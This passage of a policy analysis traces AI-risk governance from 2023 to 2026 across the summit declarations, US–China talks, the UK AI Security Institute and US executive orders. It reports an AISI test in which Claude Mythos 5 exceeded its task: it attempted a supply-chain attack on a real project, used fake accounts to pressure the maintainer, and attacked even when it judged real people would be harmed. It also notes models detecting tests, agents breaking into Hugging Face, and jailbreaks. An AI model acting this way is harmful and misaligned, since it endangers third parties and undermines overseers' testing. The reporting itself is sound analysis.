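American objections had little to do with the text's gaps on safety. Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity", and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. According to *France’s AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by the London think tank RUSI, cites a report in The Times that Washington had demanded a text without existential risk, environmental impact or the United Nations. The final version contains nothing on existential risk but plenty on environmental impact and the United Nations. The organisers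 had their own reasons for leaving existential risk out, so American pressure may not have caused the omission.

British ministers complained that the Paris declaration was too weak. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the technology minister Clark (2025) said the UK had worked with the French throughout on wording that balanced opportunity with security, but could not agree to all of it. The minister Twycross (2025) wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the declaration offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided "harder questions around national security". The UK did sign other agreements in Paris, on cybersecurity, sustainability and work.

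The UK's explanation is consistent with its renaming of the AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute in the same month. The UK may also have declined to sign because the US did. Before the summit, Bradley had argued that if the US refused, the UK should "strongly consider also declining to sign". Events the following year suggest that this motive mattered more than ministers admitted.

### New Delhi, February 2026

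India organised the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) around seven "chakras", or pillars, which include skills, science, energy efficiency and access to AI for poorer countries. The word "voluntary" appears in the text ten times, and the words "risk" and "safety" do not appear.

A section called "Secure and Trusted AI" comes closest to the categories of misuse, accident and loss of control. In it, governments recognised "the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks. They did not specify whether security meant stopping criminals from misusing AI or protecting AI systems from hackers, and it could mean either. The word "robust" relates loosely to preventing accidents. Nothing in the text corresponds to loss of control. Governments said only that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important".

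| Text | Misuse | Accident | Loss of control | Endorsed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Named, with concern about cyber and biological risks | "Unintentional" harm | "Issues of control" | 28 countries and the EU, with the US and China |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors | General promise to prevent and remedy harm | Evading human oversight | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
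| Paris, 2025 | Only risks to information | Not named | Not named | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US and UK |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Only "security" | Only "robust" AI | Not named | 91 countries and organisations by 24 February, with the US, China and the UK |

The United States signed this time, although Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, had said the day before the text came out, "We totally reject global governance of AI", as Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported. The two positions are compatible because the declaration has no binding rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took American approval as proof that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was less dismissive. He thought it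 was most important to have any commitments at all, and wanted governments to turn them into law.

The UK also signed the New Delhi declaration, although the text has even less on national security than the one the UK refused to sign in Paris and is no clearer about global governance. At all four summits, the UK and the US made the same choice about whether to sign. Four cases are too few to prove that one country followed the other, but the UK's official reason for refusing in Paris does not explain why it signed in New Delhi.

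India delayed publishing the New Delhi Declaration by a day to gather more endorsements. Eighty-six countries had endorsed it when it was published. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, and by 24 February the total was 91, including international organisations, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The endorsers include Russia, Iran and Cuba.

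Changes of host and of American president between 2023 and 2025 explain the weak wording better than the long guest list does. It is harder to find a sentence that suits ninety governments than one that suits thirty, but the United States and China, whose agreement matters most, both accepted the stronger text at Bletchley. The UK wanted a meeting about extreme risks, France wanted one about investment and the public interest, and India wanted one about sharing the benefits. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls the event more a trade show than a policy conference, although attendees still discussed safety.

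### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which the Bletchley governments commissioned, provides the summits with scientific evidence. An interim version came out in time for Seoul, the first full edition shortly before Paris, and the second shortly before New Delhi. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs it. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute and at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, run the secretariat.

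More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate its advisory panel. The published list of nominators includes China, India, the UK, the EU and the United Nations, but not the United States, although many of the writers and senior advisers work at American universities. The panel comments only on technical matters, and the writers recommend no policies. The writers have full discretion over the content, so no government can strike out a sentence as it could from a declaration, but governments also don't have to agree with what they write.

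Bengio and colleagues' International AI Safety Report sorts the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, citing the Bletchley Declaration for this focus. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to avoid overlapping with a new UN panel. The British scope paper of 2023 had divided the work in much the same way. The report thus kept to the Bletchley agenda after governments had stopped negotiating over it.

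Bengio and colleagues saw only rudimentary forms of the abilities needed for loss of control, but they thought AI systems were improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. They also described wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is. Some think it implausible, while others consider it likely enough to need attention now because the result would be so severe.

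Much of the dispute is about how far and how fast AI will advance. Progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research. Testing may not settle the disagreement, because models have become more likely to detect when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A system may therefore get a good result because it is safe, or only because it detected the test.

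Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. Five months after they published, the break-in at Hugging Face provided some of the evidence governments lacked.

The report's influence on the summits has been modest. According to RUSI's account of the Paris summit, the first edition was discussed in a back room. At a side event there, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, told Bengio that the report was "very, very long" and that she had read only the first 100 of its 400 pages in Chinese, according to Hersey. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who wrote a foreword to the second edition, tied AI safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power, which were also themes of the declaration his government was about to publish.

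### Trump and Xi, autumn 2026

Human control of AI returned to diplomacy through talks between the United States and China. When Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September 2026, he urged safeguards on AI while Donald Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). Their officials had just held a first dialogue on the subject, even though Trump was rejecting guardrails in public (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

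*‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of that meeting, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI and keep it under human control. This repeats Bletchley's pairing of misuse and control in stronger words, and China has used similar language in its own governance frameworks. The American side stressed other things. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, and that the White House announced they would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

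The new term, "superintelligence", did little to clarify which systems the two leaders meant. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump afterwards described a shared interest in superintelligence but no discussion of how to define it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Their agreement would not cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face if they used the word as researchers usually do, but it would cover those agents and even spelling checkers if they meant AI in general.

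Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reported that Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. BigGo Finance gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails". China's account was again that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

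The three statements differ in scope. Trump's "guardrails" could mean any safeguard against any danger. The Chinese formula applies to all AI but leaves open which humans are to have control, and a government that values political control might well mean itself. Bessent's version is the most specific, but it covers only armed forces. Its condition of "taking part" is also weaker than control, since an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds has taken part in the decision.

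Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that Bessent's agreement is also missing from every written statement that followed the talks. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Without a common text, each government can hold the other only to what officials told reporters.

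Neither the US-China understanding nor the four summit declarations require companies in either country to change anything. The US tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. The UK is planning an AI compact for the G20. The part of the US-China understanding that either side could most easily use is the safety channel announced in September, for example if an AI agent launched in one country broke into a company in the other.

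## The United Kingdom: from safety to security, and back to human control

Since 2023, three prime ministers have each described the purpose of Britain's AI testing institute differently. Rishi Sunak's government founded it as the AI Safety Institute and named loss of control among its subjects. In February 2025 Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI, and spoke mostly about criminals and hostile states. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, has kept the name but wants governments to agree that humans must always control AI. The institute's research has changed much less than ministers' speeches. Parliament has not yet required any developer to submit a frontier model for testing.

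### Sunak: a danger nobody could rule out

A week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak's government published a discussion paper on the risks of frontier AI. Officials gave loss of control its own heading, next to misuse and harms to society such as bias and lost jobs. They thought it could happen in two ways. People might hand more and more decisions to AI systems whose goals differ from theirs, because it is convenient or competitors are doing it. Or a capable system might act to weaken human control, for example by deceiving the people in charge.

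The Government Office for Science wrote in an annex, *Future risks of frontier AI*, that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI that was "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". Many experts considered this highly unlikely, because a system would have to outpace people's countermeasures and gain control over critical systems. The officials described five scenarios for 2030 rather than making a forecast. The scenarios differed in how capable AI was, who owned it and how well safety measures worked.

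Being unable to rule out a danger is a much better reason to study it than to restrict anyone, and Sunak's policy followed that logic. When he announced the institute, he said that humanity could lose control of AI completely in the most extreme and unlikely case, but told people not to lose sleep over it.

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding document, the UK government said it wanted to keep progress in AI from catching the country off guard. It argued that only governments could run tests bearing on national security, because testers need very sensitive knowledge. The institute would test AI systems for abilities that could help attackers, effects on society, weaknesses in the systems' own security, and loss of control. It was not a regulator. It needed a company's agreement to examine an unreleased model, and it had no power to stop a release. The document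 also stated that "Both AI safety and security are in scope", which makes the institute's later change of name look smaller than it sounded.

### Starmer: similar research under a new name

Ministers were still using the word "safety" two weeks before they dropped it. On 29 January 2025 Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, sent the chair of the Commons science committee the International AI Safety Report, with a letter about "steps we are taking to ensure AI safety".

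On 14 February Kyle announced the new name. The government said the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle linked the new name to economic growth and said the institute's work would not change.

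The published plans from before and after the renaming mostly support the claim of continuity.

| Subject | Founding plan, 2023 | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and hacking | Tests of abilities that could help attackers | Cyber and chemical-biological risks |
| Crime | No heading of its own | A programme on criminal misuse |
| Loss of control | Named as such | "Risks from autonomous systems" |
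| Effects on people and society | Bias, discrimination, privacy, manipulation, trust in institutions | Influence on people stays; bias goes |

The founding plan had included bias, so dropping it narrowed the institute's work. Excluding free speech was odder, because the plan had not listed it as a research subject, so ministers were ruling out something the institute was not doing. They may have had an American audience in mind. Vice President Vance had attacked European regulation in Paris three days earlier, and the US government renamed its own institute that June.

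The AI Security Institute still covers loss of control, under the heading "risks from autonomous systems", which it lists among the most serious emerging risks from AI. It says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive, so outsiders cannot fully check what has changed. Its published work suggests that some research on society also continued. One of its research areas is "human influence", and in June 2026 it released a test, in five languages, of whether AI systems disclose their identity when users ask.

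The clearest evidence is the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, which reported that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. The Institute measured this with simplified tasks, such as copying itself onto other computers without help or doing pieces of AI research that might speed up the development of later models. These tasks measure only ability, not whether a model would use it or succeed against people defending their systems.

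The researchers also tested safeguards against misuse by trying to "jailbreak" models, or get round their safety rules. Jailbreaking one model took experts about 40 times as much effort as jailbreaking another released six months earlier, but the institute still found a way to jailbreak every system it tested. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* mentions the remaining weaknesses but emphasises the progress, praising "huge strides".

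Kyle had not confined the institute to misuse. In a 2025 letter to Parliament about its work, he cited the International AI Safety Report and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. MI5, the domestic intelligence service, also took the idea seriously. In a House of Lords exchange in January 2026, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a peer quoted MI5's director-general on "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". The minister replied that the government would stay vigilant and that existing regulators would draw on AISI's findings. A House of Lords Library briefing for peers described the routes to loss of control as theoretical and their likelihood as uncertain.

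When ministers addressed the public, however, they wrote about attackers. *AI cyber threats*, an open letter from two ministers (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), told business leaders in April 2026 that serious cyberattacks used to depend on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that new AI models could now do work that once required such skill. Brundage and colleagues had made the same argument in 2018, drawing on a research workshop, when the evidence for it was much weaker.

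### AISI's own incident

In July 2026 one of AISI's tests went wrong while the institute was measuring the hacking ability of several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

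In the worst run, it attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. It submitted the code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept it, and AISI found no real-world harm.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a blog post summarising the institute's August incident report, says AISI's security team noticed the problem on 28 July, when data left a testing system through the anonymity network Tor. The team then reviewed 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI accepted part of the blame, writing that "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour".

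So far this is an accident in the ordinary sense, and the AI Security Institute responded with engineering improvements to its containment and monitoring. But it also asked why the model had behaved this way. In October, its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) treated "failures of model alignment" as a contributing cause.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Mythos 5 attacked because it thought everything was part of the exercise. That would be a factual mistake, which better instructions might prevent. The study recreated the situation in simulation and questioned the model about it. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The AI Security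 Institute reported that telling the model its target was a real and unrelated person did not make attacks less common.

That weakens the innocent explanation without proving a sinister one, because a model's written reasoning may not reveal what drives its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They advised testers to count bad behaviour as evidence even when a model writes that it believes it is in a simulation. Otherwise a developer could explain away almost any test failure. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much they improved.

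AISI's researchers called the event a "security incident", described the agents' actions as "unsanctioned" and attributed them partly to failures of alignment. They did not present it as loss of control, which seems right, since the institute could end the runs. Ministers made little use of the incident. In his written statement to Parliament on 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, asked the country to prepare for "the possibility" of serious incidents in which agents act beyond their instructions. He did not mention that agents had acted this way in a government laboratory eleven weeks earlier.

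### Burnham: from national security to human control

Burnham, too, first described the dangers of AI in terms of security. In September Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. The Financial Times had also reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Asked about both in the Commons, Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

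Narayan went further in his speech of 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). The minister called for "machines that leave us, human beings, in charge" and compared AISI to the factory inspectorate of 1833. He said earlier laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little until the state hired inspectors, at first only four. The comparison is a good argument for expertise, but the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter mills, while AISI has no legal right to examine models.

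In its press release for the speech, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office explicitly named "AI loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". It proposed to address this risk through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government had designed to protect hospitals, energy and water from attackers. In the written statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said ministers were considering how organisations could identify and report near misses, and how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm.

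Using a bill that was already in the House of Lords is sensible and much quicker than drafting a new one. But a cyber law regulates the organisations that an AI system might damage, while loss of control begins with the company that builds the system. These proposals give no one the power to shut a model down.

Most of the concrete work in the October package concerned hacking. Two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 software weaknesses in 18 government departments, and Narayan extended the programme. He also confirmed that AISI was testing the newest models, after several weeks of talks with developers and the US government to "retain access". *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that Narayan called a breach of Britain's cyber defences "likely, if not inevitable".

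### The letter of 29 November

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, supplied the argument for the next change of emphasis. They wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and he asked them to publish the four-page letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes their central judgement, which begins "We believe, though remain highly uncertain". They thought AI could, on the current course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

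Their reasoning starts from the fact that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this speeds up the work. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, describes a feedback loop in which a more capable model does more research, which yields a still more capable model. Researchers would call this recursive self-improvement if the whole process ran without people. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and the institute saw reasons why progress might slow down as well as speed up.

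The primer also connects this loop to misuse and loss of control. With faster progress, models that can help with hacking or biological weapons would arrive sooner, perhaps before anyone had measured their abilities or tested safeguards. As AI systems do more of the work, each generation has more influence on the next, until people may no longer understand what they have built.

The letter's strongest figures are on hacking. According to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, AISI had found that the length of cyber tasks a model could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still. Going from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks would take two years at the older rate and fifteen months at five months per doubling. These figures measure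 ability, which an attacker could exploit as easily as a disobedient system could, so they support the warning about misuse at least as well as the warning about control.

The letter's argument about control relies more on a lack of evidence. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the letter's claim that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. This lack of evidence does not show that the techniques will fail. De Zoete and Burnikell anticipated the reply that governments should wait and see, writing that clear signs of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was already under way.

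### The four guardrails and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He read out the institute's judgement, including the words "highly uncertain", and said it was not "all doom". In his prepared statement he was firmer, saying that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" and that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The headlines did not show how unsure the scientists were.

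*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails" on which Burnham wants international agreement. AI should be under human control, which means that it does what people want and that people can tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be transparent about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Finally, AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept out of the hands of "bad actors".

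Control and misuse each have a guardrail. Transparency and independent checks, the usual remedies for accidents, would help against every kind of danger. The control guardrail is ambitious because Järviniemi and colleagues had just shown how hard it can be to tell why a model went wrong, even afterwards and with the transcripts available.

Burnham hopes that the G20, a group of the largest economies, will adopt the guardrails as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that he wants leaders to sign it at a summit that November. China already uses the phrase "always under human control", so it could probably accept the principle. The United States would be harder to persuade, and Britain will be tempted, as earlier summit hosts were, to cut whatever a large country dislikes. AISI will publish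 details of proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, which may give negotiators something more precise to debate.

### The attack on the welfare department

Burnham made his case a few days after a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions, to take some services offline. He told MPs that, judging by the attack's speed and nature, the attackers had used AI tools. The investigation was still under way, and the authorities had not identified who was responsible. He also said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

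In one announcement, the prime minister warned that AI might escape human control and cited an attack in which somebody had apparently used it as intended. The example doesn't quite support the warning. If criminals broke into the DWP with AI tools, the tools did what the criminals wanted, so the attack isn't evidence about whether AI will stay under control. Its value to Burnham was probably political, because voters and MPs can understand a benefits system that stops working more easily than an abstract idea like recursive self-improvement.

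Even the misuse label is provisional while nobody knows who was responsible, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

The government's responses to the attack were all cyber defence measures. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation, a review of the lessons for other departments and a check of defences across government. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair, and the government promised a National Cyber Action Plan for 9 December. The recent Budget had already increased funding for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence.

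### Duties and requests

Very little of this requires AI developers to do anything. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will create duties backed by fines, but they will apply to the organisations that attackers target and to their suppliers.

| Measure | Who would have to act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious cyberattacks within 24 hours | Essential services, data centres, managed IT providers | In the Bill, which Parliament has not yet passed |
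| Applying the Bill's rules to government services | Departments such as the DWP | Planned amendment, which commits only to a review |
| Reporting near misses and loss-of-control risks | Undecided | Ministers are considering it |
| Being open about risks and accepting tests by AISI | AI developers | Request |
| Not releasing a system whose risks the developer cannot control | AI developers | Appeal in Narayan's October speech |
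| The Manchester Compact | G20 governments | Proposal for 2027 |

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In September 2026 a committee chair was still asking Narayan, in a letter published by the UK Parliament, whether voluntary commitments were enough after the Hugging Face break-in, and what duty companies had to report such incidents. Narayan said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", but did not say when. Until it does, a company that refuses to show AISI its next model breaks no law, and ministers can only negotiate with it, as they did this autumn.

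## The White House: from broad safety to tests of hacking ability

For about a year, the United States, unlike Britain, required AI developers to tell the government about frontier models, under an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it, as Donald Trump did on his first day back in office. Trump's own order of June 2026 brought back government review of new models, but companies can choose whether to take part, and the official test measures a model's hacking ability.

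### Biden's order: three dangers and a measure of size

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The order dealt with fraud, discrimination, lost jobs and privacy as well as national security. Its strictest rules were for "dual-use foundation models". ("Dual-use" is an old term for technology with both civilian and military uses.) These were models that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), were useful for many kinds of work, and were good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

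Biden's officials gave three examples of such a risk. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It might find flaws in software and exploit them automatically against many targets. Or it might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The first two are misuse. The third is close to loss of control, though the wording doesn't specify whether the model or its user does the evading. It was still much more exact than the phrase "issues of control", which governments agreed on at Bletchley that week.

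A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. Paul Scharre of the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) explained that this was because anyone who has the model can often remove its training to refuse dangerous requests, for a few hundred dollars.

Nobody can know a model's dangerous skills before testing it, so Biden used the size of the training run as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department wrote a better rule, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, probably more than any model had used at the time. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. This kind of legal trigger, called a compute threshold, applies regardless of what the model can do.

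The legal force came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over private industry for national defence. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, say who held the finished model and how they protected it from theft, and hand over the results of "red-team" tests, in which specialists attack a system to find its flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, was to write guidance on such tests. Until then, companies had to share whatever results they had on biological weapons, software flaws, the use of tools to influence events, and the possibility of a model copying itself.

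The reporting rule required companies to share information but gave officials no power to stop a release. During that interim period, a company that had never tested for self-copying had no results on it to hand over. The Commerce Department began requiring reports in early 2024. That September it proposed a permanent regulation but had not finalized it when Trump took office.

### The 2024 memorandum: who tests for what

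A year after the order, the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave instructions to national security agencies. It traces the risks of AI to "deliberate misuse and accidents", among other things. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had criticised that pairing five years earlier. The memorandum has no separate category for loss of control, but includes it in the list of things to test.

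The memorandum divided the testing among three bodies. The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, would be the companies' main contact and would test new models before release for risks in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and "system autonomy", without using secret information. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, would run classified tests of the models' hacking ability. The Department of Energy, which looks after the nuclear arsenal, would test for nuclear and radiological risks.

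The institute had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models. It was to check whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether it could automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute warned about a similar feedback loop two years later. If the institute found a serious danger, it would send its recommendations to the developer. Biden also told agencies to give priority to research on AI safety, which could include interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings to explain its behavior.

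Companies could refuse all of these tests. The memorandum's effect also depended on who won the election twelve days later, because all the deadlines for the testing work fell after the next president took office.

### Trump's first year: from AISI to CAISI

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which ended the duty to report. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The new order required no tests and did not define a category of dangerous models. In it, he told officials to find and undo whatever they had done under Biden's order that stood in the way of the new policy, and to write an action plan within 180 days.

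In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said officials had for too long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American models with foreign ones, look for backdoors in rival countries' systems, and resist "burdensome" regulation by foreign governments.

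"System autonomy", which the memorandum had listed beside those three subjects, was missing. The words "such as" meant it could still be included, but "demonstrable" made that harder, because in 2025 almost all the evidence for loss of control came from laboratory experiments. An official could now argue that the Hugging Face break-in met the standard.

Testing continued after the institute became CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the institute in August 2024, and according to AI Law Wiki (2026), CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Under these agreements, government staff can examine models before release, including in classified settings.

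### The AI Action Plan, July 2025

America's AI Action Plan is mostly about building more AI faster and selling it abroad. But the White House also warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks in areas such as cyberattacks and weapons, and it gave CAISI the job of working with developers to evaluate them. It wanted institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. It also told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, much as Britain dropped bias from its institute's work.

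One passage goes beyond misuse. The White House acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that experts often cannot explain a particular output. It proposed a research programme on interpreting AI systems, controlling them and making them resistant to attack. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would lead it, with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation.

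This is the work that people worried about loss of control have long asked governments to fund. The plan's reason for it, though, was that commanders cannot rely on systems whose behaviour nobody can predict, which holds back the military use of AI. The national security commission had treated accidents in the same way in 2021. The research would be useful for either purpose, but a programme aimed at dependable military systems might well stop once they are dependable enough to use, long before anyone could say that a much more capable system would stay under control.

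### Mythos and the draft order

The administration became interested in reviewing models because of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026. The model could find very complicated flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that, by Anthropic's count, it had already found thousands of flaws. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House, which had set out to free AI from government constraints, was now preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models.

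Cybersecurity had not been an early priority for Trump, who had cut the staff and budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend American networks. Axios reported on 20 May that a draft order would ask developers to share models with the government at least 90 days before public release. SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, reported "up to 90 days". Trump called off the signing at the last minute, telling reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it." He also said the order could have hurt American competitiveness.

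Trump signed a version of the order with a 30-day limit on 2 June. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former chief adviser on AI, secured the shorter period, a voluntary scheme and a restriction to advanced models. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser, also pushed for a clause against licensing.

Less was lost in those two weeks than it might seem. Axios had already described the scheme as voluntary in May, before the signing was called off. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, noted that the final text was nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May. The commentary *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* calls the cut from 90 days to 30 the main difference and supports it, arguing that many AI products don't last 90 days.

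### How the 2026 order works

In Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump says he aims to protect computer systems from attack, protect American inventions from theft, and develop AI further.

1. Agencies including the NSA, CISA and the Treasury design a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also decide how high a score makes a model a "covered frontier model".
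2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model before everyone else in order to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

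The order gives defenders a head start because a model that finds flaws in software is as useful to a thief as to a bank's security staff. Trump also ordered a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and agencies can share the flaws they find and agree on which to repair first. He wanted rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to have access to the new tools.

Another section tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. It clearly deals with misuse, and it assumes there is a person to prosecute. The order never addresses a model that attacks without instructions.

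Three days later Trump signed a memorandum on the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the memorandum requires the systems they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". So the administration does care whether people can control AI, at least in the systems the government itself uses.

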